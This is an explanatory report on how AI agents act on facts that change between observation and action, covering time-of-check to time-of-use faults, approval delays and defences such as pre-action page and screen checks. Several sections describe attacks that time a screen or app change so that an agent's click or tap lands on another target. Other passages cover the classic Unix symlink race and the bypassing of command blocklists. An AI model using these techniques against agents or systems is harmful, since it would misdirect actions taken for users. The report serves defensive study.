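# Stale decisions: when an AI agent acts after its reasons have expired

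## The gap between an agent's decision and its effect

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by reading information and calling tools in a loop. Some time always passes between when an agent reads a fact and when an action based on it takes effect. During that time, a price can move or a colleague can edit the same document. A decision is stale when something it is based on has changed since the agent observed it. Many stale decisions are harmless because the change doesn't matter to the action. In other cases, the change removes the reason for acting, so the agent does the wrong thing even if it reasoned correctly about what it had read.

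Operating system programmers met this problem decades before language models existed, but the delays in their programs usually lasted thousandths of a second. With agents, the delays last from seconds to days.

### The agent loop

Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, called a harness, connects it to the world. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to a program outside the model to read or change something. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer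 prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives the user a final answer.

An agent asked to free storage space might make one tool call to list the stored files and a second to check whether any job (a program that runs on a schedule or on request) refers to a certain large, old file. If none does, a third call deletes the file. The deletion is right only if no job needs the file. A fact like this, which must hold for a decision to be right, is a premise of the decision, whether or not the agent stated it.

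The loop only adds text. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. OpenAI's engineers want this because the server can then reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier part. As a side effect, facts stay in the prompt after they have stopped being true. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that work in parallel, gives an example in which an agent reads an item x and gets the value v0. Another program then changes x to v1, but the agent goes on treating v0 as the value of x in every later step. Only another read of x, or a message about the change from the software around the agent, can correct this.

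Codex does send such messages when the user changes the working directory or the approval settings in the middle of a conversation. The harness can add a note about these changes to the prompt because they pass through it, but it can't do the same when somebody else alters a file on a shared server. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but it makes that version from the old conversation without checking whether anything outside it has changed.

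### Five moments

Five moments mark the path from reading to acting.

| Moment | What happens | In the case of the clean-up agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool returns a fact | The job list contains no reference to the file |
| Decision | The model produces a tool call that would change something | The model requests the deletion |
| Approval | A person or a rule permits the call | The owner of the storage allows it |
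| Dispatch | The harness sends the call to the outside system | The delete command leaves for the storage server |
| Effect | The outside system changes | The file is gone |

The gap is the time from the first moment to the last. If the five moments fall at times t₁ to t₅, then

gap = t₅ − t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃) + (t₅ − t₄).

Many actions need no approval, so their second and third intervals merge into one short step, but the first interval always remains. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that standard mathematical models of decision-making treat the world as fixed while the agent chooses. An agent that needs computation time δ cannot base its action at time t on anything it observed later than t − δ. Approval and queueing make that cutoff even earlier.

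Model inference, the computation that produces the model's next output, takes up most of the first interval. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a program that reviews each tool call before it runs. It reports 3.75 seconds per step for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, measured over 277 steps, and the review added another 1.57 seconds. So a safety check that looks only at the proposed call also makes the decision slightly older by the time it takes effect.

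At least one step separates reading a fact from acting on it. At 3.75 seconds per step, an agent that reads a fact at the start of a plan and uses it twenty steps later is relying on information that is 75 seconds old, and plans can be much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds from when the agent started work until it stopped. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Turn length doesn't measure the gap directly, because an agent takes many new readings during a turn. But by the end of a turn, a fact the agent read at the start and never checked again is as old as the turn, and one from an earlier turn is older still. Lyu and colleagues put the longest agent runs at hours or even days.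 *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed systems, suggests there is little pressure to shorten them: 66% of the agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and for 17% the operators had set no limit at all. Much of their work runs in the background, where even a slow agent is faster than the person who would otherwise do it.

Human approval usually takes longer than inference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways people control agents and identifies one category, runtime approval, that pauses the agent mid-run so that a person can make a decision. By default, Claude Code requires this approval for every action, but Anthropic found that use of full automatic approval rises with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by the 750th session.

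*Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (Choi and Joshi, 2026) compares how long agents wait for tools with how long they might wait for people. In traces from coding agents, half of ordinary tool calls finished within 1.10 seconds and 90% within 2.03 seconds. People take tens of minutes to answer email and can take hours to review code written by agents. Choi and Joshi therefore use 30 minutes as a reference wait for human approval. This is an informed assumption, because their experiments use synthetic waiting times rather than records of real approvals.

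They study whether a server should keep the model's working memory of the conversation during the wait, move it to cheaper hardware, or discard it and recompute it later. The choice doesn't affect how old the agent's facts are, because all three options restore the same text. An agent that resumes after half an hour has the same information it had when it stopped.

After approval, an action may still wait in a queue or need retries, and these delays are easy to overlook because they are normally short. An October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows the harm they can do in ordinary automation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to programs named Enactors, which install plans that give customers' computers the addresses of a service. An Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force.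 On the night of October 19, one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, a second Enactor installed a much newer plan everywhere. By the time the slow Enactor reached the main address of DynamoDB, a database service, its check was out of date, and it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as outdated, even though it was now in use. This removed every address for the service in that region, and customers could not open new connections to it for almost three hours.

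The start and end of the timeline are also less clear than the table suggests. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that an agent may read from a copy of the data that lags behind the original, in which case the fact is already old when the agent reads it. At the end of the timeline, a system can carry out a change but fail to confirm it in time. The agent then sees an error even though the change succeeded, and if it tries again, it acts on a state that its first attempt has already altered.

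### The same fault in ordinary programs

In computer security, checking a condition and then acting on it after it may have changed is called time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) is the classic account, and its main example comes from Unix.

Some Unix programs run with the administrator's full powers even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program should write to a file the user names only if the user could have written to it without the program's help. The program first uses the operating system's `access` call to check whether the user may write to the file with that name. If so, it uses a second call, `open`, to open the file with that name for writing. Because the program has the administrator's powers, `open` would succeed on any file, so only the `access` check stops the user from writing to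 files they don't have permission to change.

Suppose the user names `/tmp/X`, a file they own, so the check succeeds. Before the program reaches `open`, the user deletes `/tmp/X` and replaces it with a link of the same name to `/etc/passwd`, the system's password file. The program then opens `/tmp/X`, and the user can write to the password file. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

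Bishop and Dilger describe two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit such a flaw. There must be an interval between two operations, the second of which assumes the result of the first still holds, and someone must be able to make that assumption false during the interval. They explain that the attack works with file names because Unix looks up a name each time a program uses it, so another process can make the name lead to a different file between uses. Once a program has opened a file, it holds a file descriptor, a number that leads directly to the file and that no other process can redirect. A program that checks and writes through the same descriptor is safe from this attack.

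Using a permanent identifier for a file solves only part of the problem for an agent. It would ensure that the file the clean-up agent deletes is the one it examined, but no identifier can prevent a job from starting to need that file between the examination and the deletion.

Wei and Pu (2005) widened the idea to include pairs of file operations in which the first is not a check. Their paper, *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, lists 224 pairs in Linux that can produce the fault, many of them of this kind. For example, a program that deletes a file and then creates a new one under the same name relies on the name still being free, but doesn't check that it is. The two operations are usually only milliseconds apart, which makes an attack hard to time. Even so, Wei and Pu counted 20 public security advisories about such faults between 2000 and 2004, including 11 in which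 an attacker could gain administrator privileges.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the concept to language-model agents. It studies the gap between successive tool calls, which averaged about 1.7 seconds in one of its test environments. Two tool calls are not ordinarily atomic, meaning they don't run as a single indivisible step, so data can change between them. The change may come from an attacker or from an innocent process that happens to alter the same data.

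The length of the gap matters most for these innocent changes. Suppose that other people and programs change a given record once a day on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one change during a gap of g hours is then 1 − e^(−g/24). For a gap of one millisecond that is about one in 86 million. For a single agent step of 3.75 seconds it is about one in 23,000, and for a wait of 45 minutes about 3%. A programmer could reasonably ignore the first of these where no attacker was about. An organisation whose agents ask for a hundred approvals a day, each with such a wait, should expect about three of them to rest on a record that has changed. (An attacker does not act at random moments, so the formula gives no comfort there.)

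A second difference from Unix programs is that an agent assembles its sequence of calls while it runs, in response to a particular request, so there is no finished program to search beforehand. Bishop and Dilger could build a tool that searched Unix programs for suspicious pairs of checks and uses because both appear in the source code. There is still little research on the problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found two about TOCTOU, yet one of the four root causes it identifies across the field is authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever".

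### A file, a job and a late permission

At 10:00 the clean-up agent from the earlier case finds a stored file that no job refers to, and asks the storage owner for permission to delete it. The owner is busy. At 10:30 a colleague starts a new job that refers to the file. At 10:45 the owner reads the request and approves it.

Deletions do go wrong in this way. The clean-up routine at AWS removed a plan that had just come into use. The manual for Git, the program most software developers use to track versions, warns that its clean-up command may delete an object that another process is using but has not yet recorded a reference to, and that this can corrupt the whole collection. Git reduces the danger by keeping anything that has changed recently, but such a rule would not protect the file here, which is old and has only just become useful.

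Nobody in the example has made a mistake. The agent's look-up was correct at 10:00, and its context still contains the result. The owner did give permission, but in response to a request that described the storage as it was 45 minutes earlier. The colleague had no reason to suspect a pending deletion. The current list of jobs contains the new reference, but no one has checked it since 10:00. A faster model would not have helped, because inference took only a few seconds and the rest of the gap was spent waiting for the owner.

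At 10:45, the harness could send the delete command immediately, since the owner has allowed it. The agent could instead look up the jobs again first, or go back to the owner with what it finds. The storage system could also block the deletion of any file that a job refers to, regardless of what the agent and the owner have agreed.

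## When a change makes a decision wrong

Suppose that at 10:30 the colleague had only corrected a spelling mistake in the old file's description instead of starting a job. The clean-up agent's decision to delete the file would have been stale, because the record it rested on had changed. But deleting the file at 10:45 would still have been right, because no job needed it, so the decision would not have been invalidated. A decision is invalidated when a premise it needs is no longer true, as happened in the original story when the colleague started a job that needed the file.

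The usual definition of a TOCTOU fault already contains this restriction. Entry 367 of the CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers changes between check and use that happen "in a way that invalidates the results of the check" (GCVE, *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*).

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, illustrate the distinction with an agent that proposes to refund 80 pounds for a defective order and then waits for approval. The refund has five premises: the customer received the order, it has a defect, nobody has refunded it yet, 80 pounds is within the agent's limit (100 pounds when the agent looked), and the agent has authority to issue refunds. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes during the wait or the limit falls to 90 pounds, but not if the limit falls to 50 pounds or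 another worker issues the refund first. All four events give some record a new version number, so Lyu and colleagues call each of them a version conflict, but only the last two are also decision conflicts. They also count it as a decision conflict when nobody can verify a premise any longer. That is a good reason to hold the refund back, but the premise may still be true, so the decision isn't necessarily invalidated in the sense used here.

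Communications engineers have put much the same distinction into a formula. They usually measure freshness by the age of information, t − U(t), where t is the present time and U(t) is the time stamp on the last update to arrive. In *The Age of Incorrect Information*, Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019) object that this number grows even while the receiver's information is correct. Their alternative is zero while the information is correct and t − V(t) otherwise, where V(t) is when it was last correct. Suppose a monitor received an update an hour ago that a machine was at its normal temperature, and the machine began to overheat ten minutes ago. The information is an hour old but has been incorrect for only ten minutes. The new measure grows during the error because an overheating machine suffers more damage the longer nobody reacts. For a single action by an agent, how long the premise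 has been false matters less than whether it is false when the action takes effect.

Sources define "stale" and "invalidated" differently. *HTTP Caching* (RFC Editor), which sets the web's caching rules, calls a stored page stale once its allotted lifetime has run out, even if the original hasn't changed. In that case the server can reply "not modified", and the cache may keep using its copy. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is not valid on the screen at dispatch, which this report calls "invalidated". *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) uses both words for versions of that failure. An action is "stale" if it rests on an old observation although a newer one was available before the decision became final, and "invalidated" if it was correct when it became final but became wrong before it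 reached the application.

### Three kinds of change

Zheng and colleagues express the distinction as a condition that a program can check. The condition P(u, s), where u is the change an agent proposes and s is the state of the system, is true when the operation's own requirements hold, current policy allows it, the data are intact and nobody has already made the change. An event that occurs after the agent reads the state but before its change takes effect can make P false, give the record a new version while P stays true, or change only something outside the record, such as a log. In their example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a dataset. The table shows this example alongside the refund.

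| Kind of change | Promoting a snapshot (version 17 when read) | Refunding 80 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| A needed premise becomes false | The snapshot fails validation; version 18 | The limit falls to 50 pounds |
| The record changes but the premises stay true | An audit counter goes up; version 18 | The limit falls to 90 pounds |
| Nothing relevant changes | A monitoring note appears elsewhere; still version 17 | Another customer changes address |

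Whether a change makes a decision wrong depends on the action as well as the event. For example, a failed validation makes it wrong to promote a snapshot but doesn't make it wrong to delete it.

The version number doesn't reliably show whether a decision still holds. It goes from 17 to 18 whether or not the promotion is still right, and it can stay the same when a premise fails. Zheng and colleagues give two examples of the second problem: deleting a stored item after a new job starts to refer to it in a separate table, and adding workers to a job after other work has used up the shared quota. The clean-up agent's file is also an example, because the list of jobs changed at 10:30 but the file did not. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that relies on a vendor's certificate. The issuer revokes the certificate, but the document the agent read stays byte-for-byte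 the same.

### Wrong target, wrong value, too late

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten of the browser agents tested could act on a decision that a change had made wrong. It sorts the causes into interface changes, data changes and expiring states.

Interface changes can send an action to the wrong target. For example, an agent may decide to open advertisement A in a rotating display, but advertisement B has replaced it by the time the agent clicks. The agent can usually avoid this by selecting the target by a stable identifier instead of its position on the screen. If the target has disappeared, the action then typically fails rather than affecting something else.

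An identifier doesn't help when the target stays the same but a value the decision depends on changes. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most 600 dollars. If the price is 500 dollars when the agent checks and 700 when it presses the button, the agent presses the right button but breaks the user's limit. Some decisions depend on how a value has changed over time. If the instruction is to buy a share whose price is rising, the price may rise while the agent plans and then drop sharply before it buys. Checking the price once more would reveal the drop only if the agent compared it with a recent earlier price.

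Other actions are valid only for a limited time. A one-time login code can expire before the agent submits it, even though the page looks the same, and the server then rejects the code. The immediate harm is small, but an agent that always needs longer than the code lasts will fail on every retry. The agent could often know the expiry time in advance, unlike the time of a price change.

Jiang and colleagues state their general condition in terms of what an action refers to. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u the state when the action reaches it, and Bind(a, s) the concrete element or value that action a refers to in state s. The fault occurs when

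s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something other than what it referred to when the agent looked. (The first half follows from the second, because the binding depends only on the action and the state.)

This describes a displaced click well, but it is not the same as invalidation. If the ticket goes from 500 to 550 dollars, the value behind the purchase has changed, so the condition holds, yet the purchase is still within the user's instruction. With the login code, the agent types the same digits into the same field. The binding is unchanged, unless validity counts as part of the value, but the action is still wrong. One has to know an action's premises to tell whether it is still right.

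### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the colleague starts the job at 10:30 and cancels it at 10:40. At 10:45 no job needs the file, so the decision to delete it is stale but not invalidated, even though its premise was false for ten minutes. Maatouk and colleagues' measure likewise returns to zero once the old information is correct again. Whether those ten minutes matter depends on how the premise is stated. If the job ran before the colleague cancelled it, and someone may have to repeat the run, the deletion needs the stronger premise that no job has used the file recently, which is false in this case.

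A stated premise can also turn false while the action remains the best one. Suppose the agent justified the refund by the defect and an inspector then finds no defect, but the shop refunds every return within thirty days. Strictly speaking, the defect was never a premise, because the decision could be right without it. The real premise was "defective or within thirty days", and it still holds. But a program can check only the premises it has on record. In the refund example, Lyu and colleagues' program requires a new plan when the defect turns out not to exist.

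He and Yu offer two standards for such cases. Under the strict one, every value the agent saw while reasoning must still hold at one common moment. Under the weaker one, an action may go ahead after its inputs have changed if it passes a fresh test against the current state and policy, even if the original reasoning no longer holds. The thirty-day refund fails the strict standard but could pass the weaker one. If only the outcome counts, the weaker standard seems enough. But if a manager approved the refund because of the defect, that reason is part of what the manager agreed to, and it would be safer to ask again.

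A better action can become available while the premises of a decision remain true. Suppose an agent decides to buy an item because it is in stock and within budget, but before it places the order, a second shop offers the item for less. Lyu and colleagues note that passing their premise checks does not show that the agent chose the optimal action. The second shop's offer invalidates the decision only if the user had asked for the lowest price.

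An agent may depend on a fact that it never looked up, such as the shared quota for extra workers. If other work uses up the quota during the gap, that change invalidates the decision without making it stale, because nothing the agent observed has changed. Reading the same records again would not reveal the problem. If the quota had run out before the agent began, the decision was wrong from the start. Su and colleagues also exclude actions that were wrong from the start from their definition of staleness. They set v(a, s) to 1 if action a is valid on screen s and to 0 if it isn't, and count an action as stale only when v(a, o) > v(a, s), where o is the screen the agent observed and s is the screen at dispatch. This means the action was valid on the observed screen but invalid by the time it was dispatched.

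These definitions apply no matter who made the change, so an agent's own earlier action can make its next decision wrong. An agent that plans to delete lines 10 to 12 of a file and then line 40 will remove the wrong line, because the first deletion moves every later line up by three. Chen and Wang describe a similar problem on a screen, where an earlier click can reach the application while the agent is choosing its next action from an older screenshot. An agent may also retry a request that has already succeeded. Zheng and colleagues cover this case by requiring that nobody has already made the change. These cases should be easier to handle than someone else's edits, because the harness sent the earlier actions and can keep a record of them.

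An observation can also be old when it arrives. The RFC Editor's caching standard counts a page's age from the moment the original server generated or last confirmed it, including time in intermediate stores and in transit. The same convention suits agents. If a price list reaches an agent through a copy that is half an hour old, and the agent acts 6.5 seconds later, the price has had just over half an hour to change.

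### How quickly premises fail

The formula for random changes to a record works for premises too, as an illustration and not a measurement. If premise-breaking changes arrive at an average rate r, the chance of at least one during a gap d is

1 − exp(−r d).

If a premise breaks once every ten hours on average, r is 0.1 per hour. If a decision depends on ten such premises and they break independently, their rates add up to 1 per hour.

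| Gap | One premise | Ten premises |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 seconds | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 45 minutes | 7% | 53% |
| Three days | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The shortest gap is the average time between screenshot and action that Xu (2026) measured on ten desktop tasks in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. The times ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. The middle gap is the storage owner's delay, and the longest could be the wait for an approval over a long weekend.

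The rate r covers only changes that break a premise, so it is lower than the rate at which records change. Suppose a record changes every two hours on average and one change in five breaks the premise, which again makes one break per ten hours. After 45 minutes, the decision has a 31% chance of being stale and a 7% chance that a change has broken its premise. A rule that blocked every stale decision would stop about three good actions for every bad one.

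The formula gives the chance that a premise has failed at some point, which over long gaps can be far higher than the chance that it is false at the end. If somebody repairs each break, at random moments and at an average rate m, the chance that the premise is false after a gap d is

r/(r + m) × (1 − exp(−(r + m) d)).

If repairs take two hours on average, the chance is about 17% after three days instead of 99.9%. Neither formula fits a known expiry, such as that of a login code that works for thirty seconds and then stops working.

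Real changes also come in bursts. One break per ten hours is about 17 a week. If all 17 fall within one hour of weekly maintenance, a 45-minute gap at a random time of the week has only about a 1% chance of containing one, while a gap inside that hour almost certainly does. An agent used to deal with outages would do much of its work in hours when many things change. One event can also break several premises together. Ten premises that always fail together have the same 7% risk as one premise, rather than the 53% they would have if they failed independently.

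The model fails worst when someone gains from the agent's mistake. Traders look for orders whose prices are out of date, so an old order is most likely to be filled when its price is wrong. Attackers also choose when to act. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that checked a record and then wrote to it in a separate step. It made unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts when changes came at random times, but in 45.5% when the experimenters placed the changes between the check and the write, the same share as with no check.

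## Screens, web pages and tool results that change before the action

Most experiments on language-model agents deliberately introduce a change in the gap before the agent acts, as Zheng and colleagues did in the harsher of their two tests. These experiments show how agents respond to such changes but reveal much less about how often they happen. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 cover agents that call tools, browse the web, and operate desktop computers and phones.

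### Tasks that leave room for a change

Lilienthal and Hong counted the tasks in which an agent could act on stale information, not how often agents did so. They built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, a collection of 97 agent tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat accounts. They dropped tasks about malicious instructions and tasks that need only one tool call, which left 66. Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls. They labelled a task as exposed if an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it not having changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were exposed.

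That is a high share, but the test is easy to meet. Almost any task in which one step depends on another qualifies, even if the calendar never changes in the second or two between the calls.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three remedies on an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one, a model rewrote the user's request before the agent planned, to encourage self-contained actions and a fresh check right before acting. The rewriting reduced the number of tasks with exposed plans only from 55 to 53 out of 66. The researchers suggest that the requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

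Another remedy was a monitor that scanned the agent's calls for ordered pairs of tools that could form a check followed by a use. GPT-4o had marked these pairs beforehand from the tool descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the exposed reference sequences and only 14% of the exposed sequences that the agent planned itself. It scored 0.62 and 0.57 on the two sets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The descriptions show what two tools can do, but whether the second call relies on the first depends on the user's request.

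The third remedy, tool fusing, joins a marked pair of calls into a single tool, so the second call no longer waits for the model to process the first result. In the workplace-chat environment, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. If a record changes once a day on average, at random moments, the chance of a change between the calls falls from about one in 51,000 to about one in 1.2 million.

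Another program can still write to the data during those 0.07 seconds, so a fused pair isn't strictly atomic. Fusing also works only when ordinary code can connect the two calls. A fused tool can look up the members of a chat channel and message each of them, but it can't read an invoice and judge whether to pay it, because the model has to make that judgement between the calls. And fusing depends on the monitor to find the pairs, so the 86% of exposed plans that the monitor missed would keep their full gap.

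With all three remedies in place, the share of executed runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%. The paper does not explain how the starting figure can be 12% when 55 of 66 plans, or 83%, were exposed. The 12% may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12%. If so, flagged runs fell from about eight to about five, and most exposed runs were not counted. Either way, a difference of three runs is too small to show that the combination works, and the reduction in the gap is the firmer result.

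### Clicks that land on something else

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynWeb, that tests for this failure directly. Nine of its 14 cases use web pages they built, which change on a fixed schedule while the agent plans, and the other five use real websites. They ran ten open-source browser agents on every case. Seven agents failed all 14. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five cases in which only the layout moved and failed the remaining nine, which included a changed price and an expired code. In total, 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case ended in failure.

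The three stronger agents act on named elements of the page, such as a particular button, while most of the others click at a position on the screen. Reading the page's structure isn't enough. Midscene, one of the seven agents that failed everything, receives that structure along with a screenshot but still clicks by position, so a shifted layout misleads it just as it would an agent that receives only screenshots.

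These results show that the failure is easy to produce, but 125 out of 140 doesn't estimate how often it happens in normal use, because the pages change at moments that suit the test. In the ticket case, the page after the click doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no second chance to notice it. In two of the real cases, the agent has to report the current price of Apple shares or of Bitcoin, and its answer is marked wrong if the price on the page has already changed. Those prices change every few seconds, so an agent that plans for ten seconds has little chance of passing, and a person reading the price aloud would sometimes fail too. The rotating promotions on the eBay and Amazon home pages are better evidence, because they are ordinary page changes that can send a click to the wrong product.

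Xu measured the average gap of 6.51 seconds on the desktop with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In further trials, the screen changed one second after the screenshot. When a new window covered the whole screen, Claude's click landed on it in 30 of 45 trials. When a small window appeared where Claude was about to click, the click landed on it in all 45. GPT-4o hit the same small window in 58% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus in none, but neither model had detected the change. Their results differed because they aimed at slightly different points on the same button, and Qwen's clicks fell 5 to 20 pixels outside the window. No clicks landed on a banner that appeared in the corner of the screen.

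Phone agents have a similar delay between looking at the screen and tapping it. Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap: Action Rebinding Attacks against Android GUI Agents*, tested six open-source agents and timed five of them. The average delay ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Most of the agents used qwen3-vl-plus, and one used a nine-billion-parameter model made for phones. Android delivers a tap to whatever app is in front, and the agents didn't check which app that was. In an example with no attacker, a call comes in while the agent is about to send a message, and the agent's tap answers the call.

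In their staged tests, a different app came to the front during the delay, and every agent's tap went to that app in every trial. They also note that a forced pause for extra reasoning, which some agents use as a safety measure, lengthens the delay and makes the fault easier to exploit. They tested no new defence. Comparing the name of the app in front with the name of the app in the screenshot would be a simple first defence, though it would miss changes within a single app.

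### Checking just before the action

Jiang and colleagues tried the simplest defence, adding a reminder about page updates to the agent's standing instructions, and saw no measurable improvement. Being more careful doesn't help the model here, because it chooses its action from the old page and takes no part in what happens afterwards.

Their own defence, pre-execution validation, works outside the model. While the agent plans, two standard browser features record changes to the page: elements that appear or disappear, new text, different element sizes, and changed attributes, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. Just before the action, the program checks this record. If it contains any change, the program cancels the action and alerts the user; otherwise the action goes ahead. The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

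Jiang and colleagues tested this defence on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case went wrong at least once without the defence, and none did with it. The check can't happen at the same moment as the click, so a gap of about 0.13 seconds remains, down from the roughly ten seconds the agent spent planning.

They also tested how easily someone could hit the remaining gap. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. If w is shorter than b − a, a well-timed change lands inside the gap with probability

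w / (b − a).

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, the formula gives a success rate of 2.6%. In practice, changes at a fixed moment succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts and changes at random moments in 3 of 1,000, about a tenth of the predicted rate. Jiang and colleagues had warned that real planning times and gaps are less regular than the formula assumes. This irregularity is part of what protects the agent. If its planning time varied by only half a second, the formula would give 26%.

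Xu built a similar check for the desktop. The check takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the agent used. It cancels the click if the area around the target looks different, if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a new window has a title containing a word such as "warning". With Claude, it stopped the click in all 180 trials that involved a visible change.

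In another 45 trials, the change altered what a click on the page would do without changing any pixels. The check stopped the action in one trial, and only because the browser happened to flicker. Jiang and colleagues' method can detect some such changes because it monitors the page's structure, but it can't detect changes in other windows on the desktop. Neither method can detect a change that the screen doesn't show yet, such as an item selling out on the shop's server. Both would also miss the new job that made the clean-up agent's file necessary, unless the list of jobs happened to be open and up to date.

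Cancelling a wrong action can leave the user's task unfinished. In four of DynWeb's nine built cases, the agent should do nothing after the change, because the ticket or the auction has become too expensive, the share price has dropped, or the item has sold out. In the other five, the user still wants something, such as to read an article or log in, and cancelling the click leaves that undone. Jiang and colleagues record whether the wrong action happened, but for their test of the defence they don't report how many tasks the agent finished.

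According to Rashidi's survey, this kind of evidence has a wider weakness because researchers on agent security usually test their defences against attacks they designed themselves. One exception in the survey is a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub, which found that between 69% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. Nobody has yet run an equivalent test of these pre-action checks on a large sample of ordinary, changing web pages.

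### Needless stops

A check that cancels an action after any change will sometimes cancel one that was still right. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts of a page can cause unnecessary pauses. Their program ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but it cancels the action if even one new word appears anywhere on the page. If a login page displays a countdown, its text changes every second, so the rule as they describe it would block a login code even if the agent submitted it before it expired.

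Xu looked for needless stops and found none in 30 trials without interference. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and an agent may click dozens of times in one task. The desktop also changed unusually little, by less than 0.05% of the screen per second. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, the 0.2% limit corresponds to a square about 64 pixels wide, smaller than most advertisements.

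In a later study, Su and colleagues compared this check with no check and with their own system, NightWatch. They used 100 ordinary desktop tasks and 49 web tasks in which the page changes by itself, and ran every task three times with an agent based on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

| Method | Stale steps, desktop | Success, desktop | Success, changing web pages |
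|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17.4% | 66.3% | 39.5% |
| Xu's screen comparison | 12.2% | 67.3% | 33.3% |
| NightWatch | 8.3% | 68.0% | 44.2% |

The screen comparison reduced stale steps on the desktop, but on the web the agent succeeded in 49 of 147 runs (33.3%) with it and 58 without it. The drop came mostly from live dashboards and short-lived notifications. Su and colleagues attribute it to the comparison's inability to tell a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the numbers are small. In a separate set of runs, an agent with a fixed two-second wait and no check also scored 33.3%, so chance or small differences in the software could account for the whole drop. It is safer to conclude that the comparison didn't help on these pages than that it did harm.

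NightWatch uses a small 0.8-billion-parameter model, rather than pixel comparison, to monitor the screen continuously. Before a click, the model runs fixed checks, such as whether the element the agent chose is still in the same place and whether something new covers it. If it detects with high confidence that the target has gone or changed, the software cancels the click and lets the agent decide again from the current screen. It does this at most twice per step, so that a page that keeps changing can't block the agent forever.

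On the changing web pages, NightWatch cancelled about six actions in every 100 steps. When Su and colleagues switched off only this function, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed before the action took effect rose from 3.6% to 15.9%, and success fell from 44.2% to 36.1%. But with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, success on these pages was 34.7% both with NightWatch and without any check.

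A program can also avoid needless stops by comparing only the values that matter. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) presents a check for actions that a person has approved, such as a payment. It compares the payee and amount the person saw with the values the browser is sending, ignoring differences in spacing or capital letters. A reloaded advertisement doesn't stop the payment, but a different payee or amount does, and the request then goes back to the person. This works well for payments because the two values that matter are known in advance. For an open-ended task, someone first has to work out which values matter.

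### An action that carries its own condition

Checks by outside software always leave some gap between the check and the click, because a browser has no single operation that does both. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers treat an agent as one more source of clicks and keystrokes, and let the page keep changing in the meantime. One of the two browser features they propose would freeze a small part of the page, such as the area around a button, for the moment of the click, while the rest of the page kept running.

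The other would let the agent send an action with a precondition, such as the target's identity, its position, or a digest (a short code computed from the relevant parts of the page, which changes if they do). The browser would carry out the action only if the precondition still held. Otherwise it would return an error, and the agent would look at the page again and make a new plan.

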